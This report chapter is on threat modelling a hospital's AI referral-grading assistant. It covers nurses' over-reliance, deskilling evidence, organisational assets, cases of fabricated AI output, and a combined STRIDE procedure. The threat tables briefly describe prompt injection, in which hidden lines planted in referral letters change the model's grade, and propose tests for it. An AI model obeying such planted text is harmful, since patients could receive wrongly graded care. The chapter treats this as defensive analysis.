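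The other two experiments involved professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI beat them by 5.9 points on political attitudes. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off after five to ten months. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for the hospital, because a nurse confirms a grade within minutes, before any such effect could wear off. However, the nurse can check a claim against the letter, while a policy question has no correct answer to look up.

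### Explanations, warnings and thinking first

Having the model explain its grade may not prevent over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. This agrees with Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations without feedback were associated with worse decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that most studies have measured whether a model's diagnosis is correct and neglected how its explanation affects physicians. An explanation would help more if it pointed to the exact lines of the letter, because the nurse could then check it, but it couldn't point to a line the model had missed.

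Warnings are easy to add, but there is little reason to expect a general one to help much. Shostack mentions the small note under many chatbots that asks people to check important information, and observes that people look at the answer instead. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their persuasive effect. People can learn from such a label who wrote a message but not whether it is wrong, so the result is only indirectly relevant. But a notice on all forty letters has a similar weakness, because the nurse can't tell from it which four to worry about.

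The hospital could also make nurses think for themselves, and Sterz and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In one, people have to consider a case for some time before making a final decision. This seems to offset some of the influence of the system's answer, but people accept the system less readily. In the other, people see the system's output only after making up their own minds, so it can't influence their first judgement. If either method added two minutes per letter, nurses would spend almost 1,700 extra hours a year grading all 50,000 letters. The hospital might use it only for letters where a wrong "routine" would be most dangerous.

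Sterz and colleagues report that people can become better at spotting a system's errors by practising on them, although such measures have had inconsistent benefits. Practice could also slow the loss of skill that may follow months of confirming grades.

Another approach is to have nurses review fewer letters. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a set of possible answers guaranteed to include the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, limiting people's choices to the set made the final decisions more accurate.

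The method suits tasks with many possible answers better than it suits the hospital's task, which has only two, "urgent" and "routine". If a set leaves out the right grade, it can contain only the wrong one, and the system would act on that grade without showing the letter to a nurse. A 95% guarantee allows up to 2,500 such letters a year, and the nurses would check only letters whose set included the right grade.

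### Whether this is just a usability problem

A security specialist could reasonably say that over-reliance is the responsibility of the people who design interfaces and plan shifts, because they already study its causes and the remedies fall within their work. Encryption won't make a nurse read a letter, and a security team that tried to redesign the nurse's job might do it badly.

The specialist is right about who should do most of the repairs. But a usability team normally checks whether people can work quickly and without frustration, and an assistant whose grades nurses confirm in two seconds could easily pass. Finding over-reliance requires including wrong proposals in the test and counting how many the nurses accept. Security teams are used to testing a defence by trying to make it fail, so they would be good at insisting on this.

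The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence overreliance* calls over-reliance a vulnerability, partly because attackers can manipulate a model's output. This fits Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a vulnerability, since over-reliance can leave an urgent patient with a routine appointment. Security teams already record weaknesses that other people must fix, such as a flaw in a supplier's software. The hospital's team can record over-reliance in the same way and leave the new screen to a designer.

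## What an organisation can lose

When a nurse accepts a wrong "routine" grade, the patient who then waits for months suffers most. The hospital may lose something too, and its loss can outlast the decision. Its nurses may have lost the habit of judging letters for themselves, or nobody may be able to establish who was accountable for the grade. Organisational assets are the capabilities and relationships that a whole organisation depends on, whichever systems it uses. They are business assets, so they don't appear on a data flow diagram.

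The table covers six of them, with invented examples.

| Asset | How the hospital could lose it | Who would notice | What it could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear responsibility for decisions | Managers rely on the nurse to catch errors, and the nurse assumes somebody has tested the model | A patient who complains and gets no answer | The share of past grades for which the hospital can name who was answerable |
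| Staff skill | Nurses confirm grades for months and rarely form their own | Probably nobody, while the assistant is running | Accuracy on letters that nurses grade unaided |
| Ability to work without the system | Managers cut nurses' hours to fit the faster process | Everyone, on the first day of an outage | Letters graded per hour in a drill with the assistant off |
| Public trust | The hospital denies an error that later comes out | Referring practices, patients and journalists | Complaints, and the share of referrals that practices mark "urgent" |
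| Legal compliance | Staff use the assistant for a task nobody approved | A regulator or a patient's lawyer | Unapproved uses that turn up in an audit |
| Independence from the supplier | The system prompt and procedures suit only one company's model | The purchasing team, when the contract comes up for renewal | Days needed to switch, and the replacement's accuracy on the same letters |

None of these losses would set off a technical alarm. Most would go unnoticed until someone outside the hospital discovered them or the hospital needed what it had lost.

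### Do people lose skill when AI helps them?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The date of the examination determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of unassisted examinations in the three months before the change and in 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

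The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. Even with the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials had used such software.

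The bigger problem is that nobody assigned patients at random to the periods before and after. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. She also criticises the lack of data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were looking less carefully. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, and Budzyń and colleagues concede that an unusually good spell may have ended.

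A newer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
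|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The inexperienced group could also have improved anyway in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, and this could have hidden a loss.

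The two studies, which share an author, also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also discuss a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not fall over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result "a reassuring signal", though three years is again long enough for ordinary learning to hide a decline.

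*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A temporary loss of skill is plausible, but there is no good evidence of a permanent one. A temporary loss would matter at the hospital, because a nurse working through an outage would be in the same position as the Polish doctors, having used the assistant the day before. But reading a letter is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, so the hospital would have to measure the effect on its own nurses.

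Suppose nurses grade 85% of letters correctly without help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy to 80%, the hospital would need about 900 unaided grades from before the launch and another 900 from later, along with consultants' grades for comparison. This is feasible, because the hospital gets 900 letters in four and a half days. However, it can't collect the first set once the nurses have started using the assistant.

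### Working without the assistant or its supplier

Nurses could keep all their skill and still be unable to cope with an outage. Suppose grading a letter takes three minutes with the assistant and eight without. The 200 letters that arrive each day then take 10 hours of nurses' time with it and almost 27 without. If managers have cut nurses' time to 10 hours a day, the nurses can grade only 75 letters a day during an outage. The backlog grows by 125 letters a day and reaches 625 after five days.

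The STRIDE check for denial of service would identify the outage itself as a threat. The usual defences, such as a second server, make an outage less likely but don't help the hospital get through one. Switching the assistant off for an afternoon would show how many letters the nurses can handle and whether they still know the procedure.

The supplier can also cause trouble without an outage, by raising its price or withdrawing the version of the model the hospital has tested. A hospital that can still grade letters by hand can refuse the new terms, at least for a while, but one that has lost the skill or the staff has to accept them. It is therefore best to consider these three assets together.

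The hospital could test how dependent it is on its supplier by running its consultant-graded letters through another company's model. If that model does much worse until developers rewrite the system prompt, switching would take at least as long as the rewrite. Running its own model would free the hospital from the supplier but give it more machines and software to defend.

### The Air Canada ruling

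In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Under the policy on the page it linked to, people could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund, but didn't get one.

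Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which was C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

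The ruling shows that an organisation can release a system to the public without deciding who is responsible for its output, and that a court may then decide. It is weak evidence about language models, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The sum was also trivial for an airline.

Whoever decided that the nurse needs to see only a summary should share responsibility with the nurse who clicks "confirm". The hospital should record the name of whoever made that decision before anything goes wrong. The nurse is still partly answerable, because checking is part of the nurse's job. It wasn't Moffatt's job, so the tribunal's point about customers doesn't apply directly to the nurse.

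### Two official documents with invented facts

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist. Paoli (2025) says it also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

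According to the letters and emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, a welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had also used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors.

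An approved tool had therefore spread to tasks that the client hadn't approved, and an organisation can easily lose compliance this way without any attacker. At the hospital, staff might start pasting patients' complaints into the assistant to draft replies, and the supplier would then receive information that the contract doesn't cover.

The employment department complained that nobody had told it about the role of AI in the errors, and that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. It demanded A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations stood. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", meaning that the firm had human checks but people didn't carry them out.

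The second case led to inquiries in 2026. West Midlands Police had advised a safety group in Birmingham on whether supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, should attend a match there in November 2025. The group's advice led to a ban on the supporters. According to Sky Sports, the force's report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from a Google search, then apologised and wrote that it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. A committee of MPs later found that Copilot had produced more of the inaccurate evidence (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*).

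Guildford retired in January. In August, the IOPC, which investigates serious complaints about the police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him and four others (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did not help keep it out of briefings, and that a senior officer failed to ensure that the main briefing was accurate. It says Guildford may have failed to scrutinise that briefing. These are still allegations. If they are right, three people in turn could have stopped the error and none did, so adding another reviewer at the hospital might not help unless each reviewer knows what to check.

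The investigation into the force covers alleged bias against the Maccabi supporters and the handling of sensitive intelligence as well as the use of Copilot, so nobody can attribute Guildford's departure to AI alone. Three well-publicised cases also don't show how often such losses happen, because organisations that found similar errors before anyone else did had little reason to announce them.

### Is reputation an asset?

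Reputation is one of NIST's examples of an asset, but in these cases damage to it was mostly a consequence of other failures. In its letter, the Australian department described reputational risk as a result of the errors. Deloitte's report had the same false references in July as in August, but they could only hurt the firm's reputation once people knew about them. To prevent the damage, somebody had to look up the references.

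The hospital's reputation can also suffer when nothing else has gone wrong. Someone might circulate a forged screenshot in which the assistant grades a cancer patient as routine. The hospital would need a way to prove the screenshot was fake, such as a complete log, so it can't leave reputation out of its threat model altogether.

Reputation is still a bad asset to put at the top of the list, because the easiest way to protect it is often to keep quiet, which can backfire. In the statement published by Westminster Brief, the Home Secretary criticised the police for overstating the threat from the supporters and for misleading the public, including through Guildford's claim to MPs that the force hadn't used AI to prepare its intelligence reports.

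Public trust is a better entry, provided the hospital means trust it has earned. Sky News' *West Midlands Police Chief Constable Craig Guildford to retire* (2026) reports that officials were already discussing how the force could "rebuild trust and confidence". Trust is of practical use to the hospital because a practice that no longer believes the grades may mark every referral "urgent", and the nurses then lose a clue about which patients can't wait. The hospital should list trust as an asset and record damage to reputation as an effect of losing something else.

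### A multiplier for socio-technical alignment

Could all this go into a risk calculation? In December 2025, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, reviewed risk standards, textbooks and research on AI risk. They found no method that explicitly includes the interaction between people, technology and organisation in its mathematical expression of risk. They call their review targeted rather than exhaustive, so they may have missed one. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of triplets:

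*R* = {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}

Here *s*ᵢ is an accident scenario, *f*ᵢ its likelihood and *c*ᵢ its possible harms. They then add a term for socio-technical alignment, *STA*, meaning how well the AI, its operators and the organisation work together:

*R* = *STA* × {⟨*s*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⟩}

*STA* is above 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. *STA* depends on a technical score (for example, whether operators know the AI's limits), a human score (such as operators' competence and trust) and an organisational score (such as safety culture and training).

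Flehmig and colleagues apply this to a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI predicts whether leaking gas will become flammable within 200 seconds. They compare a simple design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its input data. The usual calculation suggests that the extra safeguards reduce risk, but Flehmig and colleagues argue that the safeguards could also increase it by complicating the operators' work. That is a good point, but they give no values for *STA*, so the example can't show which effect is larger. They acknowledge that the example isn't a formal validation.

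A hospital would struggle to estimate *STA* because the paper gives no formula for combining the three scores. Suppose it scores 0.7 for technology, 0.7 for its nurses and 1.4 for an organisation that rewards speed. The average is 0.93, the product is 0.69 and the highest score is 1.4. Flehmig and colleagues say that *STA* can fall below 1 only if all three parts are aligned, which rules out the average and the product. The highest score meets this condition, but using it would mean that training the nurses better made no difference to the result.

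A single multiplier also can't fit every scenario. The new screen in the earlier example multiplied wrong decisions by 1.29 on an ordinary day and by 1.46 during an attack, so it would need two values of *STA*. The multiplier could also cause double counting, because the hospital's attack tree already includes the chance that a nurse accepts a wrong grade.

That tree also shows that the standard expression can account for people. Flehmig and colleagues accept this, but worry that analysts will neglect factors that don't have their own symbol. They may be right. *STA* itself isn't ready for use, but the hospital could use their three headings as a reminder and include what it measures about its nurses in the likelihood of each scenario.

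### Threat model or enterprise risk management

In enterprise risk management, an organisation's leaders track everything that could seriously harm it, such as fraud or floods. A security specialist could argue that all six assets belong there. Lawyers understand compliance better than developers do, and only senior managers can decide how many nurses to employ or whether to change supplier. Most of these losses can also happen without AI. If every threat model included them, each project team would write its own inexpert version of the same list, and the hospital might have several conflicting plans for an outage.

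The argument is strong, but Deloitte's experience is a reason not to rely on it. Deloitte sells advice on risk, has a chief risk officer and had a policy on telling clients about AI. Even so, somebody used AI to complete citations and nobody checked them. Leaders who track "misuse of AI" as one risk among dozens are unlikely to know which step of which project needs a check.

The people who build and run a system know its steps, and they make small choices that affect the larger assets. At the hospital, they decide whether the log keeps the original letter, which the hospital would need to establish responsibility. They also decide whether nurses can grade letters while the assistant is off. Teams that use PASTA define business objectives in its first stage, so they can record these assets there.

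The hospital could divide the work by asking whether changing the assistant, or how people use it, would make the loss less likely or less serious. If so, the threat model should name the asset and the step that threatens it, and senior managers should decide how much risk to accept. For example, the threat model should cover a system prompt that works with only one company's model, because the developers can rewrite it. If no such change would help, the risk can stay with enterprise risk management alone. The supplier's possible bankruptcy is one such risk, because the team can't change how likely it is.

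## Building one threat model from technical and human parts

The hospital now has 59 STRIDE questions, a way to measure how its nurses rely on the assistant and a list of organisational assets. If three teams kept these in separate documents, the security team could approve a screen that makes nurses careless, and the nursing managers might never hear of an attack that works best on a busy shift. The hospital can combine the analyses into one threat model in at least three ways.

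### Three designs

The simplest way to combine the two parts is to keep STRIDE and widen the list of assets. Ditz and colleagues do this for human oversight of AI in general, and then for a system that helps doctors read retina scans. They list the four conditions for an effective reviewer alongside ordinary assets such as log-in details and patient data. They then draw the reviewer as a process, go through STRIDE's six categories and note which assets each threat endangers. For example, coercion endangers a reviewer's self-control, and bribery endangers fitting intentions.

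A team that already knows STRIDE could start on this straight away. But the questions still come from STRIDE, and adding an asset to the list doesn't help much if no question leads the team to it. The threats that Ditz and colleagues describe are all attacks, whether by outsiders, bribed staff or the AI system itself. They mention tiredness and poor working conditions when they explain the four conditions, but not among their threats. Their summary lists the AI system and the reviewers' software under denial of service, but not the reviewers, so it leaves out the doctor who has too many scans to read.

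Another design is to run a second checklist on the part of the system that contains the language model, as Shostack does with PHANTOM-B. He compares it to a photographer's fixed lens, which does one job well. PHANTOM-B would add eight questions for the hospital's one model, bringing the total to 67. The new questions would cover hallucination but, like the earlier ones, would leave out the nurse.

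The last design puts both analyses inside a staged process such as PASTA. *TRACE* is also staged, and links each STRIDE threat to a component, a data flow or a person's role. It has gates between its stages, partly to catch analyses that leave out the realities of people and suppliers.

| Design | What the hospital gains | What it costs | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE with more assets | A familiar method and a single list | A longer asset list | Accidents, and a nurse with no time |
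| Second checklist for the model | Prompts about wrong output | Eight more questions and some duplicates | The nurse and the organisation |
| Staged process | A link from each threat to a decision that matters | The most time and paperwork | Anything that no stage has a question for |

The hospital can combine all three by using the longer asset list, asking extra questions about the nurse as well as the model, and working in a fixed order that starts with the decision. A full PASTA exercise would be too much for most teams, but following that order takes no extra effort.

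### The Software Engineering Institute's hybrid

Researchers have combined threat modelling methods before. In 2018, Nancy Mead and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created a hybrid because no single method had done well enough in their experiment. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes how more than 250 people, from novices to professionals, tried three methods on an aircraft maintenance application and a drone system.

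The three methods were STRIDE, Security Cards and Persona non Grata. Security Cards uses a deck of cards to prompt ideas about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about the effects on people. In Persona non Grata, the team describes an unwelcome user in detail. Mead's example is Mike, a contractor who fails to get a job with a local authority and takes revenge by releasing sewage into rivers and parks. Mike resembles a real man in Queensland, Australia, who was convicted of much the same crime.

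| Method | Teams | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Few false positives | Results varied greatly between teams |
| Security Cards | 23 | Found almost every type of threat | Many false positives, and varied results |
| Persona non Grata | 17 | The most consistent results | Found only some types of threat |

None of the three methods led teams to report most of the valid threats. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, the threats the STRIDE teams reported seemed to depend more on their members' background and experience.

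The researchers couldn't simply run the methods one after another, because each expected different inputs and produced different outputs. Their hybrid has five steps:

1. Agree on definitions, a business goal, the assets and the security goals.
2. Bring together users, developers and security specialists to brainstorm with the cards, without rejecting any ideas yet.
3. Drop the attackers who are unlikely or have no realistic way in, and describe how the others would attack.
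4. Record each threat's actor, purpose, target, action, result, impact and type.
5. Continue with a formal risk assessment.

These steps keep very little of STRIDE. They don't mention a data flow diagram, and categories such as spoofing appear only as labels in step 4.

The hybrid covers people, since step 2 includes "assets, both human and system". But it requires every threat to have an actor with a purpose. A nurse who overlooks a symptom has no hostile purpose, so even if someone raised that case, the hospital's team would probably drop it in step 3.

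The researchers wanted the hybrid to produce few false positives, overlook no threats, give consistent results and have a low cost, among other things. They first tried it on one of their own scenarios. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that they then tailored it to the project managers' interests and applied it to a real, medium-sized project, but could draw no general conclusions. Mead reports no comparison with the three original methods, so it is unclear whether the hybrid was better than any of them.

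The hospital can still borrow two ideas from it. One is the mixed team, which would include at least a nurse, a consultant, a developer and a security specialist. The other is Mead's suggestion to record which group raised each issue. If the nurses raise threats that nobody else does, the hospital will know that it is worth taking nurses off the ward for an afternoon to take part.

### Is there already a method for this?

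There seems to be no established method that combines STRIDE with decision quality or people's reliance on AI, although a limited search could have missed one. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, but it covers attacks specific to AI agents. *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025) reports that practitioners who start from the needs of particular communities develop or adapt their own approaches as they go, often without secure funding. They don't follow a single defined process that a hospital could copy. Ditz and colleagues come closest to a combined method. In July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues were still calling for methods that take over-reliance into account.

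The following procedure is therefore a synthesis of existing pieces, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Name the decisions** that the system serves, who makes them and what a bad one would cost.
2. **List the assets** under three headings: technical (such as the guideline index), human (such as nurses' time and understanding) and organisational (such as staff skill).
3. **Draw the system**, showing everyone who makes a decision with its output as a process. Include suppliers, and the people who edit data or read logs.
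4. **Ask the questions**: STRIDE for every element, the reliance questions for every person who decides, and one question for each organisational asset about how the system could damage it.
5. **Mark each threat** as an attack, an accident or both.
6. **Give each threat a measure, a control and an owner.**
7. **Repeat** the affected steps after any change to the model, the data or the interface.

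The reliance questions in step 4 draw on the four conditions for an effective reviewer, with one question added at each end:

- How could the proposal be wrong if nobody has attacked the system?
- Could the nurse tell from the screen that it was wrong?
- Could the nurse still change the result?
- Does the nurse have the time and energy to check?
- What does the nurse gain or lose by disagreeing?
- When would the nurse reject a proposal that was right?

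Step 5 matters because attackers adapt, so this year's figures are a better guide to next year's accidents than to next year's attacks.

Step 6 includes an owner because threats that are everyone's responsibility tend to go unaddressed. In a study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, developers who commented on three methods also wanted clear ownership before adopting any of them.

At the hospital, the number of questions grows by about half:

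| Change | New questions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The original diagram | 59 | 59 |
| Redraw the nurse as a process | 4 | 63 |
| Add the guideline editor and the log reader, with one data flow each | 10 | 73 |
| Add the model's supplier, with a data flow for new versions | 5 | 78 |
| Ask the reliance questions about the nurse | 6 | 84 |
| Ask about each of the six organisational assets | 6 | 90 |

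### Eight threats at the hospital

A full analysis would produce many more threats than the eight in this table. Ditz and colleagues say an exhaustive analysis of their retina scanner could fill hundreds of pages.

| Threat | Main asset | How the team finds it | Attack or accident | Measure | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted guideline | Guideline index | Tampering with a data store | Both | Share of passages that match the current approved text | A second person approves each edit | Lead consultant |
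| Planted instruction | The model's proposals | Tampering with flow 1 | Attack | Share of test letters in which a hidden line changes the grade | Intake removes hidden text | Software lead |
| Unannounced model update | Grading decisions | Tampering with the flow of new versions, and the first reliance question | Both | Grades that change on a fixed set of letters | The contract requires notice and a fixed version | Software lead |
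| Omitted symptom | Grading decisions | The first reliance question | Accident | Warning signs missing from summaries, per 1,000 letters | The letter appears beside the summary | Patient safety lead |
| Hurried acceptance | Grading decisions | Denial of service against the nurse, and the fourth reliance question | Both | Share of wrong "routine" proposals that nurses accept | A second check on some letters | Head of nursing |
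| Unrecorded reasons | The log | Repudiation | Both | Share of sampled decisions that somebody can reconstruct | The log keeps the letter, the passages, the model version and the nurse's reason | Records manager |
| Lost grading skill | Staff skill | An organisational question | Accident | Accuracy on letters that nurses grade unaided | Nurses grade one letter in 20 without the assistant | Head of nursing |
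| Unclear responsibility | Clear responsibility | An organisational question | Accident | Share of past grades with a named person answerable | A named person signs off the screen and each model version | Medical director |

An analyst using STRIDE alone would probably find the corrupted guideline, the planted instruction and the unrecorded reasons. They would also find the malicious part of the model update threat if the diagram showed the flow of new versions. Finding the other four threats requires the additions to STRIDE, though redrawing the nurse as a process is enough to reveal hurried acceptance.

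Some entries cover both attacks and accidents. A guideline can be corrupted because someone reworded it maliciously or because nobody replaced an old version. The control in that row, approval by a second person, only deals with the rewording because it applies only when someone makes an edit. To catch old guidelines, the hospital would also need an expiry date on every passage.

### The unannounced model update

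Suppose the supplier replaces the model one weekend with a version that does better on the supplier's own tests. The supplier is entitled to do this, so a team that thinks of tampering as something attackers do might leave it out of the threat model. The first reliance question covers the change because the new version could be worse at reading referral letters, even if it is better at most other things.

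To notice the change, the hospital could run the same 200 letters through the assistant every Monday and compare the results with consultants' grades. Suppose the model gets 180 right before the update and 178 right after it. That difference of two could come from 14 changed grades, six from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong. If five of those eight are urgent letters that mention weight loss, the new version has a dangerous fault that the totals don't show.

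The hospital should therefore use the list of changed grades as its measure, and a consultant can read 14 letters in about an hour. Some grades will change every week even without an update, because a model can answer the same letter differently. The hospital should run the test for a few weeks before any update to learn how many changes are normal. If three are typical, it should be concerned by 14.

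If weight loss appears in only 1% of referrals, a random set of 200 letters contains about two that mention it, and the hospital could easily miss the fault. The hospital should add more letters about the most dangerous symptoms and report the results for those letters separately.

Once the test shows a change, the team doesn't need to answer all 90 questions again. The team should repeat the test for planted instructions, since the new version may follow them more readily, and count the symptoms missing from the new version's summaries. Some weeks later, the team should measure how often nurses accept wrong grades, because a model that is usually better may make nurses less careful.

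### Hurried acceptance and a compulsory second check

A second nurse is the obvious control for hurried acceptance. The figures here are invented but consistent with the earlier ones. Of the 200 letters that arrive each day, 20 are urgent, and the model wrongly proposes "routine" for two of those. It correctly proposes "routine" for another 162, making 164 in total. Nurses accept 60% of the wrong proposals, so 1.2 urgent patients a day get a routine appointment, or 300 a year.

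Now a second nurse checks all 164 proposals and catches 40% of the errors the first nurse missed. This prevents about 120 wrong grades a year. The second check also takes 8.2 hours a day at three minutes a letter, almost as much as the 10 hours the nurses already spend on grading.

If the hospital pays for the extra time, preventing each wrong grade takes about 17 hours of a nurse's work. That may be worth it, because each wrong grade affects an urgent patient. If the hospital makes the check compulsory but adds no staff, the nurses can finish only about 110 letters a day. The backlog grows by 90 a day and reaches 450 after a week, including about 45 urgent letters that nobody has graded. The second check protects decision quality by preventing one or two wrong grades in that week, but the backlog badly damages the hospital's ability to see urgent patients first.

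The check may also be less effective than it looks, because each nurse can rely on the other. If two nurses work independently and each accepts 60% of wrong grades, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% get past both. If the first nurse relaxes and accepts 80%, the share rises to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, which halves the benefit of adding a second nurse. If both relax to 80%, it rises to 64%, slightly worse than the 60% accepted by a nurse who knows there is no second check.

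A more selective check would avoid most of the delay. An ordinary search program could flag letters that contain words like "blood" when the model has proposed "routine". Suppose it flags 30 letters a day, including on average 1.5 of the day's two wrong proposals. Checking them would take an hour and a half a day and prevent about 90 wrong grades a year, which is three quarters of the benefit for less than a fifth of the time. The program won't flag a letter that describes the symptom in unusual words, and the first nurse may now pay less attention to letters without a flag, so the hospital should measure acceptance separately for those letters.

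The head of nursing owns this threat but shouldn't settle the trade-off alone, because the delay also affects patients and consultants. Somebody with authority over both assets, such as the medical director, should decide after seeing how many wrong grades are prevented and how many urgent letters are left waiting.

### Other controls that conflict

Several other controls in the table have side effects of their own.

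| Control | Helps | Harms | How to limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log keeps whole letters | Clear responsibility | Confidentiality, since there is another copy to steal | Restrict who can read it, and delete letters after a set period |
| A second person approves guideline edits | Integrity of the index | Speed, since a new warning reaches the model later | Allow emergency edits, with approval the next day |
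| The contract fixes the model version | Stable grades | Security, if the new version corrects a flaw | Set a deadline for testing each new version |
| Nurses grade one letter in 20 unaided | Staff skill | Nurses' time, by about 50 minutes a day | Use letters that the hospital needs for its measurements anyway |
| Nurses record a reason for each changed grade | Clear responsibility | Grading decisions, since agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing | Ask for reasons on a sample of confirmed grades too |

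A security team working alone would probably spot the confidentiality problem but miss the one about recorded reasons. The hospital can look for such conflicts by checking each proposed control against the whole asset list before adopting it. Eight controls and perhaps a dozen assets would require about 96 quick checks, most needing no discussion.

### Time and expertise

If a team of five spends five minutes on each question, 59 questions take about 25 person-hours and 90 take about 38. The real figure could differ a lot, but *AegisShield* (2025), which presents a tool for drafting threat models, assumes a similar range of 8 to 40 hours for a senior specialist working by hand.

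Measurement takes much more staff time. Two consultants who each spend five minutes per letter need almost 170 hours in total for 1,000 letters. The hospital can use the same letters for several rows of the table, to test model updates, count omitted symptoms and, by adding hidden lines to copies, test for planted instructions. A hospital that can't spare the time could start with 200 letters, but its estimates of over-reliance would be rough.

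Language models can do some of the drafting. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a tool that produces attack trees for an application in about nine minutes for $7.78, and its developers say the same work takes several days by hand. But *TRACE*, which also uses language models for drafting, calls them unreliable at judging severity and leaves final ratings and recommendations to people. The hospital could let a model draft answers to the 78 STRIDE questions and leave the other 12 to the people who know the ward. Those 12 would take the team about an hour, and a hospital that has already done a STRIDE analysis could start with them.

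The team also needs to understand both security and how the hospital works. *AsIf* (2024), which concerns industrial devices, surveyed 12 experts, and nine found it challenging or very challenging to identify ways to attack a system. Security training won't help the team decide which symptoms are dangerous or notice that nurses skip the summary after lunch. No single person at the hospital is likely to know all of this, which is the best practical reason for the mixed team.

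### Counting the same harm twice

More questions also produce more duplicates, because STRIDE's categories already overlap. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) places an attack that intercepts messages between two parties under four of the six. Entries in published lists overlap too. Shostack points out that OWASP has separate entries for leaked system prompts and leaked sensitive information, although both are information disclosure. *LLM in the Middle* scores the waste of a paid model's allowance twice, once assuming that the attacker needs high privileges and once assuming that they need none, so the scores differ. A team that copied both entries would have two rows with different scores for much the same threat.

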